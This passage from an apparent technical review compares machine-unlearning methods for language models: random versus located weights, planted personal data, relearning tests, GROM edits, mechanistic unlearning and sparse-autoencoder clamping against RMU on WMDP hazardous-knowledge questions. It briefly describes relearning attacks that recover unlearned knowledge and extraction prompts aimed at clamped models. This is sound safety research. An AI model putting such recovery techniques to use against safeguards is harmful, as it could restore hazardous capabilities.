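Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Writing $r$ for the ratio $p/p_{\text{ref}}$, the derivative with respect to $\log p$ is

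$$\frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}.$$

This starts at 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, it drops to about 0.18 when the answer is a hundred times less likely than at the start.

SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and divides by the length of the answer, $|y|$:

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|} \log p(y \mid x) - \delta\right)\right]$$

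The pressure now depends on the average probability (the geometric mean) that the model still assigns to the answer's tokens. With the settings that Boglioni and colleagues used ($\beta = 10$, $\delta = 1.5$), the pressure falls by a factor of about 140 as this average drops from 90% to 50%. SimNPO therefore applies almost no pressure once the average is that low, while gradient difference continues to apply it.

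### Random weights against located ones

Lee and colleagues first tested three published localization methods on models that had learned in the ordinary way. They used TOFU, which has 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and chose a tenth of them as the forget set. Each method ranked the model's value vectors, which individual MLP neurons add to the residual stream. The Activations method ranks them by how active the neuron is and how long its vector is. MemFlex ranks a vector higher if its gradient on the forget set is large and points in a different direction from its gradient on the retain set. WAGLE estimates how much each weight contributes to forgetting, with a penalty for interfering with other knowledge. They then applied NPO to the top 10% of vectors from each ranking, and to a random 10%.

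Because some methods forget more aggressively than others, they compared whole trade-off curves. They measured memorization by extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete correctly once it has the beginning. If a model needs the first four tokens of a ten-token answer to produce the rest, the extraction strength is 0.6. By mixing the weights of the original and the unlearned model in 21 different proportions, they got a curve of forgetting against retention. The area under it is the score, and higher is better:

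| Value vectors changed | LLaMA3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |

Random vectors did best in both models, though in LLaMA their lead over WAGLE was smaller than the variation between random draws. In two follow-up experiments, one with fewer vectors and one with RMU instead of NPO, WAGLE was very slightly ahead on this score but behind on another, which compares the model with one that was never trained on the forget set. It is safer to say that localization didn't help than that it did harm.

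The learning rates suggest one reason. The researchers set the rate for each method so that the model forgot nearly everything, and for Activations and WAGLE, one-sixth of the random control's rate was enough. The located vectors probably influence the forget set strongly, but they may influence the retain set just as strongly.

These localization methods could also simply have been wrong, so Lee and colleagues planted the knowledge:

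1. They trained a model on the retain set, using all its weights.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only these on the forget set.
3. They made the model unlearn the forget set, changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

They tried four objectives. Besides NPO and RMU, they used WGA, which lowers the probability of forget-set answers and pushes hardest where the model is confident, and DPO, which trains the model to prefer replies like "I don't know". The scores are averages over five random draws:

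| Objective | LLaMA3.1-8B: true location | Random location | OLMo2-7B: true location | Random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, with every p-value above 0.3. Five draws are too few to rule out a small advantage for the true location. But the largest difference between locations is 0.007, while switching objectives changes the score by as much as 0.2. The result was similar on a set of synthetic personal records, where the score was 0.482 for the true location and 0.473 for a random one.

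### How the wrong weights can do the job

One possible explanation is that these objectives guide the weights only indirectly, so training could settle on many different solutions even inside the right region. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a more direct objective in LLaMA, training the output of every MLP block to match its output in the model that had never seen the forget set. Changing the random vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the true ones.

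This makes sense if we consider how an MLP block adds up its neurons. Suppose that a model learned an author's birthplace through neuron A. Whenever A has an activation of 1, its vector now adds 3 to the score of "Lisbon". Neuron B also has an activation of 1 on the question about the birthplace. Unlearning at the right place removes the 3 from A. Unlearning at the wrong place makes B subtract 3, so that the total is again

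$$1 \times 3 + 1 \times (-3) = 0.$$

Both models now respond to this question as if they had never learned the fact, but in the second model A still stores it. If later training halves B's activation in that model, the total becomes $3 - 1.5 = 1.5$, and "Lisbon" starts to come back. The same change to B in the first model would not bring the answer back.

Extraction strength can't distinguish these models because it depends only on their outputs. A relearning test might distinguish them, but Lee and colleagues didn't run one.

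### Personal data in known weights

Boglioni and colleagues did test whether the knowledge came back. They continued training OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with the personal data of 1,200 invented people, including email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. They divided the people into six groups, and each group's data could change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. When the share was 1% or 2%, the models didn't memorise the data reliably. Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three the retain set.

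After unlearning, they measured how well each method had targeted the right weights. They gave each weight a score, such as how far the method had moved it, and calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere. A method that ignores location gets 0.5. They tried several scoring rules and kept the one most favourable to each method.

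They compared AlphaEdit, MemFlex and SimNPO with OracleGrad, which applies gradient difference to the forget groups' weights and leaves all others alone. These are the results for email addresses:

| Model and method | AUC | Email tokens still correct | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | +0.1 |
| 1B, MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | −1.5 |
| 1B, SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | −1.8 |
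| 1B, OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | −1.2 |
| 7B, AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | +0.2 |
| 7B, MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | −1.5 |
| 7B, SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | −28.8 |
| 7B, OracleGrad | 0.911 | 1.6% | −1.5 |

MMLU is a test of academic knowledge, and the last column gives the change in score in percentage points. None of the ordinary methods found the planted weights, including the two that try to locate knowledge before changing it. SimNPO still made the models forget most of the email addresses, though it greatly damaged the larger model's general knowledge. OracleGrad made them forget the addresses almost completely and did little damage. It could only change weights in the forget groups, so its high AUC isn't itself a finding.

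The relearning test involved training the last two layers of each unlearned model on other people's personal data, then asking for the forgotten data 200 times and counting how many of the 100 people in the forget set had something leak at least once. Models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many people's email addresses. Those unlearned with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those unlearned with OracleGrad leaked the fewest. SimNPO did as well as OracleGrad on phone and licence numbers. Largely the same people had data leak after both methods, so some profiles may be hard to unlearn wherever in the model the changes are made.

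### The missing control

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. Their comparison can't establish this, because they did not run gradient difference on all the weights or on a random set of weights as large as the targeted set. OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in which weights it changes, how many it changes and its objective, and any of these differences could explain the result.

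The choice of objective could plausibly explain the difference in resistance instead. SimNPO's pressure to forget fades early, and in the 1B model it left 17.7% of the email tokens correct, so more was left to leak when the relearning test began. For licence numbers, both methods had brought this figure below 1%, and both then resisted relearning equally well. We would expect this if resistance depended on how thoroughly a method forgets. But thoroughness, at least as measured by the outputs, can't be the whole explanation. In the 7B model, MemFlex and OracleGrad each left 1.6% of email tokens correct, yet MemFlex was still far more prone to leaks.

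OracleGrad also has an advantage in retention that doesn't depend on finding the forgotten data. It never changes the weights trained on the retain groups' data, while a random set of the same size would include some of them. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, by contrast, the retain set had already trained every weight in the model, so the true location had no such advantage over a random one. A fair control for LACUNA would therefore need at least two random sets of weights, one that avoids the retain groups' weights and one that doesn't.

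A later paper, *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), compares several ways of choosing which weights to change. In a controlled experiment, it accurately located the injected knowledge, but the location did not predict which intervention would work better. When it applied gradient difference to the LACUNA models, the best choice of weights depended on the kind of data, and birth cities differed from the rest. This counts against a general rule that it is best to change the weights that hold the knowledge, though the paper adds that localization may still be informative.

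### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

The two planted studies are consistent with each other. Lee and colleagues found that location made no difference to the trade-off between forgetting and retention in the model's outputs. Boglioni and colleagues found that the method that targeted the right location leaked least after more training. These findings would both hold if changes elsewhere can cancel out the knowledge but only changes at the right place remove it. The studies don't prove this explanation, because only one had a random control and only the other had a relearning test.

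*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) has both, although it chooses components of the model's activations, and nobody planted the knowledge. It tested unlearning on questions from WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and compared its chosen components with equal numbers of random ones. The figures are the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly:

| Subject and components | After unlearning | After relearning | Increase |
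|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security, chosen | 25.9 | 31.6 | 5.7 |
| Computer security, random | 19.9 | 37.6 | 17.7 |
| Biology, chosen | 22.8 | 26.4 | 3.6 |
| Biology, random | 21.6 | 29.7 | 8.1 |

On the usual test, the random components did slightly better in both subjects, but the order reversed after relearning. Someone who ran only the usual test would have concluded that the choice of components didn't matter or did harm. The questions have four options, so a model that had completely lost the knowledge would get about 25% right by guessing. The 19.9% score could even mean that the model still recognised some right answers and avoided them.

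*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes that an unlearned model resists relearning if unlearning mainly changed the weights that matter for the forget set and avoided those that matter for the retain set. On this account, the total distance the weights moved is a poor guide to resistance to relearning, because a method can make large changes to the wrong weights.

A relearning test needs a baseline, since a model can also learn something quickly for the first time. Shilov and colleagues used models that had never seen biology articles. *Compared to What?* (2026) applies the same idea to the tests themselves, trying them on models that had never learned certain facts, models that knew them, and models that knew them but were blocked from expressing them. Probes of the activations and relearning tests could reliably tell these models apart, but the models' answers could not. Yet when the paper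 used these validated tests on models unlearned with NPO, the probes indicated that the facts were gone, while the relearning tests indicated that they were still there. A probe that finds nothing is therefore not enough to show that a method has removed the knowledge.

### Location when a formula fixes the edit

NPO, SimNPO and gradient difference all let an optimiser search for a solution, which may be why they succeed in the wrong weights. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, use a formula instead. For the second matrix $W$ of an MLP block, they collect the neuron activations on the forget set as the columns of $X_f$ and those on the retain set as the columns of $X_r$. They decide in advance how the block's outputs on the forget set should change, and call this $D$. The edit $P$ is the matrix that minimises

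$$\frac{w_r}{r}\|PX_r\|^2 + \frac{w_f}{s}\|PX_f - D\|^2 + \mu\|P\|^2,$$

where $r$ and $s$ are the numbers of columns in $X_r$ and $X_f$. The first term protects the retain set, the second produces the change, and the third keeps the edit small. With $G_r = X_rX_r^\top/r$ and $G_f = X_fX_f^\top/s$, setting the derivative to zero gives an equation with exactly one solution for $P$:

$$P\,\big(w_r G_r + w_f G_f + \mu I\big) = w_f\,\frac{D X_f^\top}{s}.$$

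On most benchmarks, $D$ pushes the stream away from the direction that makes the correct next token more likely. It does this the same way at every layer, so the method can't adjust its target when the location is poor.

To choose layers, Batorski and colleagues calculate how much each MLP block directly raises the scores of correct tokens in the forget set, and subtract the same figure for the retain set. They edit the run of neighbouring layers with the highest average. They then compared these layers with others, keeping all other settings fixed. The scores combine forgetting with retained ability, and MUSE is a benchmark based on news articles and the Harry Potter books:

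| Benchmark | First layers | Random layers | Selected layers | Selected and earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 10% forgotten | 0.492 | 0.705 | 0.747 | 0.740 |
| TOFU, 5% forgotten | 0.494 | 0.492 | 0.790 | 0.735 |
| MUSE News | 45.80 | 49.11 | 55.49 | 45.53 |
| MUSE Books | 46.48 | 71.60 | 76.27 | 72.33 |

The selected layers outperformed the random ones every time, which is a better result for localization than any in the planted studies. However, each benchmark used only one random draw of layers as a control. The random layers were also edited at the strength tuned for the selected layers, and a strength that suits one set of layers can badly damage the model when applied to another.

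Another, simpler explanation for the advantage is that the selected layers were the last ones in the model in all four cases. They were layers 11 to 15 in a model with layers numbered 0 to 15, and layers 26 to 31 or 28 to 31 in models whose last layer is 31. Anyone following the rule "edit the last few layers" would have chosen the same layers without calculating anything. The rule makes sense for this kind of edit because a change that makes a particular token less likely has fewer layers to pass through before the output.

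The method's results on zsRE also suggest that unlearning depends on how close the edited weights are to the output. The best version there edited only the final matrix, which produces the token scores, and left the MLPs unchanged. After unlearning 50 facts, a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters still predicted the original answer 3.5% of the time, compared with 27.9% to 32.8% for four locate-then-edit methods. Few people would say that the model stores its facts in the final matrix, but editing that matrix is a good way to keep the model from outputting them.

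Batorski and colleagues argue that their edit, GROM, removes knowledge rather than hides it, because the edit survives when they round the weights to 4 bits. On MUSE Books, rounding raised the score for reproducing the text word for word from 0 to 72.5 in a model unlearned with SimNPO, but only from 2.4 to 2.9 in one unlearned with GROM. This helps anyone who compresses a model after unlearning. It is less convincing as evidence that the knowledge is gone, because rounding mostly undoes small changes, and a large change that only hides the knowledge could survive it just as well.

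Location seems to matter more when the edit is less freely optimised. Wang and Veitch found the same pattern with attention heads, where the selected heads had a large advantage under a fixed procedure but lost most of it under optimisation. Shilov and colleagues used no optimiser in the removal step, and its success depended entirely on having the knowledge in the right place. For GROM the pattern is only suggestive, because the comparison doesn't include optimised edits at the random layers.

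### Whether ordinary knowledge has a location

Researchers know which weights hold planted knowledge because they chose them. Ordinary training may not confine knowledge to any particular set of weights, in which case no localization method could find one.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, provide some evidence that targeting the weights that hold the knowledge often doesn't improve unlearning. They trained small models on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 more that they repeated 128 times, so that the models memorised the repeated stories. In a second version, the memorised material included strings of random tokens. They then used two methods to locate the neurons responsible, and switched those neurons off. One method removed the random strings very effectively, but neither could remove the natural stories well without harming the model's predictions on other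 text. They also proved, for a simplified linear network, that gradient descent tends to store a memorised sequence using features the network already needs for general purposes.

If that holds for large models, testing on a planted licence number may make unlearning look more effective than it is. The number is more like a random string than like what a model knows about biology, so it might be easier to separate from everything else, even in an ordinary model.

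Masking gradients doesn't guarantee a clean separation either. Ghosal and colleagues sent the repeated stories to reserved neurons, but removing those neurons still made the model worse at predicting new stories because the other neurons depended on them. Shilov and colleagues reduced this dependence by training the rest of the network with the reserved weights switched off. Boglioni and colleagues masked only the gradients, and training on ordinary text could change the planted weights along with all the others. The weights that hold an email address in LACUNA therefore also serve other functions, so OracleGrad has to adjust them carefully, whereas Shilov and colleagues could set theirs to zero.

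Moving knowledge into a chosen place is also hard once a model has learned it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) added new components to a trained model and used masked gradients to send hazardous knowledge there. With the new components removed, the model still answered 68.4% of WMDP questions correctly. The mask had kept new training out of the original weights but had not removed the knowledge already in them. Adding two mechanisms that actively pushed this knowledge out of the original weights lowered the figure.

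In the first of the two planted studies, Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings carry over to models that learned with all their weights. In the other, Boglioni and colleagues accept that knowledge in ordinary networks may not be very localized. They suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data might do better to confine it to particular weights from the start than to search for it afterwards.

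## Whether a mechanistic account or interpretable features improve unlearning

Some localization methods worked no better for unlearning than choosing weights at random. They rank parts of a network by measures such as activity or gradient size, without considering what the parts do. Knowing the steps by which a model recalls a fact might help researchers pick better targets, because changing one step may remove the fact while changing another only hides it. Another approach breaks the model's activations into features that people can interpret, then suppresses those related to the unwanted knowledge.

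### Looking a fact up and extracting it

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for using a mechanistic account. It builds on research that divides recall into two stages, much as Meng and colleagues do. Given the prompt "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of", MLPs add information about golf to the residual stream (the lookup stage), and attention heads and MLPs in later layers turn it into the answer (the extraction stage).

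Causal tracing and similar methods choose components by how strongly they affect the final answer. Guo and colleagues call this output tracing, and they expected it to favour the extraction stage. If training disables extraction, the model stops answering "golf" to this prompt, but the information is still in the residual stream. The model might still retrieve it through other heads when given a multiple-choice question, and a little further training might repair the damaged heads. If training changes the lookup stage instead, the information never enters the stream, so the unlearning should carry over to new question formats and resist relearning.

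They tested this in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One of their datasets lists 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup stage, they trained a probe at each layer to predict an athlete's sport from the activations. Probe accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of the other two models, so they chose the MLPs in those layers.

The answers in CounterFact, their other dataset, are too varied for such a probe, so they used path patching, which corrupts what one component passes to another, leaves the other paths alone, and measures the change in the gap between the scores of a right and a wrong answer. They first found the heads and MLPs that affect the output directly, which they took to be the extraction stage. They then patched the path from each MLP to that stage and took the MLPs with the largest effects to be the lookup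 stage.

Path patching also measures effects on the final answer, so for CounterFact it differs less from output tracing than the names suggest. In one CounterFact experiment, causal tracing had already selected 36% of the lookup parameters.

### Forgetting basketball

Guo and colleagues trained only the components they had chosen, using a loss that also included terms for keeping other facts and predicting ordinary text. The sets chosen by output tracing, by lookup and at random had equal numbers of parameters. As further controls, they trained random MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model.

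In one experiment, the models had to forget who plays basketball. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Components trained | Basketball players, original prompt | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
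| Random components | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Attribution patching is a fast approximation to causal tracing. After unlearning guided by either method, multiple-choice questions could still elicit most of the knowledge, as the two-stage account predicts.

The comparison with ordinary training is less impressive. The multiple-choice questions offer four sports, so a model that had forgotten everything would get about 25% right by guessing, and training all the MLPs or the whole model brought the score close to that. The right answer was also always basketball, so a model could score below 25% just by avoiding that option. Training the lookup MLPs did have slightly smaller side effects than training the whole model, scoring 1.8 points higher on MMLU and 1 point higher on other athletes.

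### Changing athletes' sports

A harder task was to reassign 16 or 64 athletes to a different one of the same three sports. The right answer varies between athletes, so a model can't succeed by avoiding one word. In the main comparison, training the lookup MLPs produced the new sport on multiple-choice questions over 40 percentage points more often than causal tracing or training the whole model. On CounterFact, training the lookup MLPs also did best on multiple-choice questions and changed slightly fewer neighbouring facts. The methods' results were much closer when every athlete in one sport had to switch to golf.

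For the relearning test, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. Relearning on CounterFact did not distinguish the methods, because no model relearned more than 7% of the facts.

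Probe results also supported the account. After edits guided by output tracing, a probe could still recover the original sport from early layers with almost 100% accuracy, and its accuracy was lowest after edits to the lookup MLPs. But the researchers had used the same kind of probe to choose which MLP layers to edit, so training those layers was likely to lower the probe's accuracy anyway.

### Would any MLPs do?

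A simpler explanation, that training any MLPs makes unlearning more robust, fails for new question formats, because the lookup MLPs beat random MLPs on multiple-choice questions in all four editing tasks. The relearning results don't rule it out. The lookup MLPs were still the best choice there, but Guo and colleagues describe random MLPs, random components, all MLPs and the whole model as "competitive". The large gap in the relearning test was between the lookup MLPs and the components chosen by output tracing, which did particularly poorly. The result therefore doesn't show that lasting removal requires knowing where the lookup stage is.

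The tuning may also have favoured the lookup MLPs, because Guo and colleagues searched for good learning rates for causal tracing, lookup and the whole model, but reused the lookup settings for random MLPs.

For the sports facts, the rule "train the early MLPs" would have selected nearly the same components, and an engineer could find that rule by trial and error. When Yang and colleagues compared editing locations purely by test scores, edits to roughly layers 3 to 8 carried over best to paraphrases. This agreement is some evidence for the two-stage account, but it also means that a search can find those layers without such an account.

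A mechanistic account might also become outdated as the model trains. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, and during training they repeatedly extracted circuits, small subnetworks that reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. The circuits changed substantially, even for a task on which the model already scored above 85%, and their attention components changed much more than their MLPs. The paper argues that choosing components in advance looks effective mainly because researchers test it on factual knowledge, which depends on the more stable MLPs. If so, the success with athletes may not carry over to unlearning a skill.

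### Sparse autoencoders

Even the right MLPs may mix wanted and unwanted knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and three unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Models that represented concepts more separately had better trade-offs between forgetting and retention under all three algorithms.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate the concepts in a model that has mixed them. It is a small network that turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer list of numbers $a$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from the list:

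$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_q a_q d_q$$

Each entry $a_q$ is the activation of a feature, and $d_q$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training typically minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_q |a_q|,$$

where the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few features. An activation vector in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 entries, and an SAE for it may have 16,000 features or more. To interpret a feature, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for a common theme.

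To unlearn a subject, researchers can pick a set $S$ of related features and clamp them, which means forcing each one to a fixed value $-c$ whenever it is active:

$$h' = h - \sum_{q \in S,\; a_q > 0} (a_q + c)\, d_q$$

If a biology feature has an activation of 3 and $c$ is 20, the clamp subtracts $23\,d_q$ from the stream. On text that activates none of the chosen features, the model runs as before. Clamping doesn't change any weights, so anyone who has the weights can switch it off.

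### The first comparison with RMU

The usual baseline for this kind of unlearning is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU trains some of the model's weights so that activations on the forget set $F$ move towards a fixed random direction $u$, while activations on the retain set $R$ stay where they were:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{F}\,\|h(x) - s\,u\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{R}\,\|h(x) - h_0(x)\|^2$$

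Here $h_0$ is the original model's activation and $s$ sets how large the new activations should be. Although RMU works on activations, it is still a black-box baseline.

RMU may hide knowledge more than it removes it. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) cites a finding that projecting a single direction out of an RMU model's activations restores much of the knowledge RMU was meant to remove. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that models relearned quickly after unlearning with RMU and other standard methods. An SAE method could therefore match RMU on a benchmark without removing any knowledge.

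In 2024, Farrell and colleagues tried clamping on WMDP's biology questions with two small Gemma models. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options, which left 172 out of 1,273 for one model.

One of their features was active on text about natural selection and adaptation. They clamped it while the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature set to zero, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99%, so it didn't need this feature to answer correctly. Clamping it to about −20 made the model give a particular wrong answer a probability above 99%. A model that had lost the knowledge would more likely have been unsure, so the clamp seems to have pushed the model towards another answer.

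Clamping 10 to 50 features at once could lower the WMDP score as far as RMU did. It caused more errors than RMU on unrelated multiple-choice questions but did less damage to predictions of ordinary web text. The researchers concluded that either SAEs or the way of intervening on them would have to change substantially.

As a control, they still used the biology features to determine when to intervene, but pushed the activations along the directions of randomly chosen features. This made unlearning much less effective in gemma-2-2b-it. In gemma-2b-it, the random directions worked just as well, so the biology features served only to detect biology in that model.

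### SAE methods that match or beat RMU

Several methods from 2025 did better. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, made clamping more selective. Their Clamp Prime method ignores very weak activations. Their Refusal Clamp method waits until one of ten biology features passes a threshold, then clamps a different feature, one whose automatic label links it to refusing requests. They combined forgetting and retention into one score,

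$$R_{\text{MMLU}} \times (1 - R_{\text{WMDP}}),$$

where $R$ is the share of the original model's accuracy above guessing that remains. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

| Method | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU subjects (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 58.6 | 57.1 | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 | 0.823 |

Refusal Clamp slightly beat RMU on the combined score because its extra forgetting outweighed its larger side effects. The comparison also favoured clamping, because the researchers chose their features by contrasting hazardous biology with harmless biology but gave RMU only Wikipedia text as its retain set. They acknowledge that this probably inflates their method's score on subjects close to biology.

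It is also doubtful that Refusal Clamp works because of what the refusal feature represents. The method sets that feature to −500, which should make refusals less likely if the label is right. A vector that large may instead work by disrupting the model. When the researchers attacked the clamped model with prompts designed to extract hazardous answers, it produced gibberish, as did the RMU model. Clamping a random feature instead would have been an informative control.

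*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses SAE features to guide a permanent change to the weights. It selects features that are active more often and more strongly on the forget set than on the retain set, then fine-tunes the model to suppress them on the forget set while preserving activations on the retain set. After a search over 200 settings per method, CRISP's best version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 30.9% on WMDP biology, compared with 34.5% for RMU and 68.3% for the original model. On harmless biology, it scored 74.1%, compared with 67.8% for RMU and 76.8% for the original. For computer security, CRISP and RMU had about the same trade-off between forgetting and retention.

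This is a good result for SAEs as a tool. It is weaker evidence that anyone understood the model, because CRISP selects features by counting and adding up activations, without anyone having to interpret them. The labels on two of the selected features would have been misleading. The feature labelled as being about flowers was also active on text about viral replication, and the one labelled as being about financial crises was also active on text about poisoning and terrorism. Unlike RMU, CRISP also includes a loss term that keeps the model's writing on the subject fluent. Training against random features with the same loss would show how much the feature selection contributed.

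*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) also reports better trade-offs than leading gradient-based methods, and more resistance to relearning. Its method also uses a classifier to determine when to intervene. So by 2025 SAE methods could compete with RMU, but their success didn't show that the features were the model's own concepts.

### Do SAEs find real features?

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from known features, just as Boglioni and colleagues planted knowledge in known weights. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. Some directions appeared often and others rarely, as features seem to in real models. The researchers then trained four SAE designs on these activations, giving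 each the correct number of features and average number active at once.

All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, which researchers would normally consider a reasonable reconstruction. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and almost all of those directions were frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. Missing rare features is a serious problem for unlearning because the hazardous or private knowledge people want to remove is usually rare.

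The team also trained baseline SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with limits on what training could change. In one baseline the feature directions stayed at their random starting values, in another the encoder did, and in a "soft-frozen" baseline each direction could move only a limited distance from its random start. On standard tests, the baselines came close to fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 and the fully trained SAEs 0.90 for how well a language model could describe their features. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 and 0.72 for changing one fact about a city while preserving others.

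These headline figures make the baselines sound more random than they were. The soft-frozen directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting points. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular target, but a soft-frozen one can still turn until its similarity with the target is

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6.$$

The best match among 73,728 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.09, so the soft-frozen SAE could learn a lot. When the directions were completely fixed, the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Concept detection barely declined, which suggests that with so many features, some will match any concept by chance.

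Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. Even if a feature has a convincing description and can be used to edit a fact, the model may not use it.

### SAEs against simpler probes

If SAEs find a model's real concepts, they should help with other tasks too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 datasets by training probes to classify text from a model's activations, for example by whether a headline appeared on the front page. They measured whether adding probes built on SAE features to five ordinary kinds of probe improved results. For each dataset, they picked the probe that did best on validation data and scored it on new examples. With plenty of data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also gave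 no consistent advantage with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and they often did worse than a standard probe on text unlike the training data.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found much the same when it tried to detect harmful requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on requests with some jailbreaks and tested them on others. Probes that used only a few SAE features did worse on the new jailbreaks than an ordinary linear probe, which was almost perfect. The researchers had expected the SAE probes to do better because they would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. In 2025, the team reported that it was moving away from SAE research, citing this result and others' failures in probing, steering and unlearning.

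Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed with part of this conclusion. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, because a classifier that depends on only a few concepts does not necessarily generalise better. The poor results would then count against a theory of generalisation rather than against SAEs specifically. The DeepMind researchers partly agreed, writing that they had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should do better, but they still found it worrying that useful applications were so hard to find.

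### Better features for unlearning

Another reply is that current SAEs are badly trained for this purpose. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, give a reason why ordinary training would miss narrow knowledge. Suppose that an activation is a sum of uncorrelated parts, where part $j$ has average squared length $E_j$ and the SAE captures a share $C_j$ of it. The reconstruction loss is then

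$$L_{\text{rec}} = \sum_j E_j(1 - C_j).$$

In a small Qwen model trained on TOFU's invented authors, the main background directions had an estimated energy about 329 times that of what remained of the forget-set activations after those directions were removed. If the background has an energy of 329 and the target an energy of 1, capturing one more per cent of the background lowers the loss by 3.29, while capturing the whole target lowers it by 1. Training therefore favours capturing more of the background over giving the target its own feature.

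The SCALPEL method adds a training term that rewards SAE features for responding similarly to different wordings of facts about one author, and differently to retained text. Its most selective features were on average 24.5 times as active on their target author as on the background, compared with 1.9 times for an ordinary SAE. In three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, SCALPEL had much better unlearning trade-offs than an ordinary SAE and was competitive with RMU and gradient difference.

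So better training can fix part of the problem. But SCALPEL, like RMU, learns from labelled forget and retain examples, so it loses the main advantage of ordinary SAEs, which is that they find features without labels. Zehavi and colleagues also stress that their method filters activations and does not erase the knowledge from the weights.

The most careful test of whether the chosen feature matters is *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, November 2026). They trained three models on invented medical notes containing names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. For each kind of data, they looked in three layers of each model for the SAE feature that, when suppressed, most lowered the data's probability. Judged by that drop in probability alone, 17 of the 36 cases would count as successes.

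They then compared each feature with random directions, applied at the same positions and with the same strength. To pass, a feature had to affect both the probability of the private text and its rank among possible continuations at least five times as much as the random directions did. The only case that passed was names in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. With the requirement lowered to twice the effect, three cases passed. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, random directions suppressed all four kinds of data more strongly than the selected features did.

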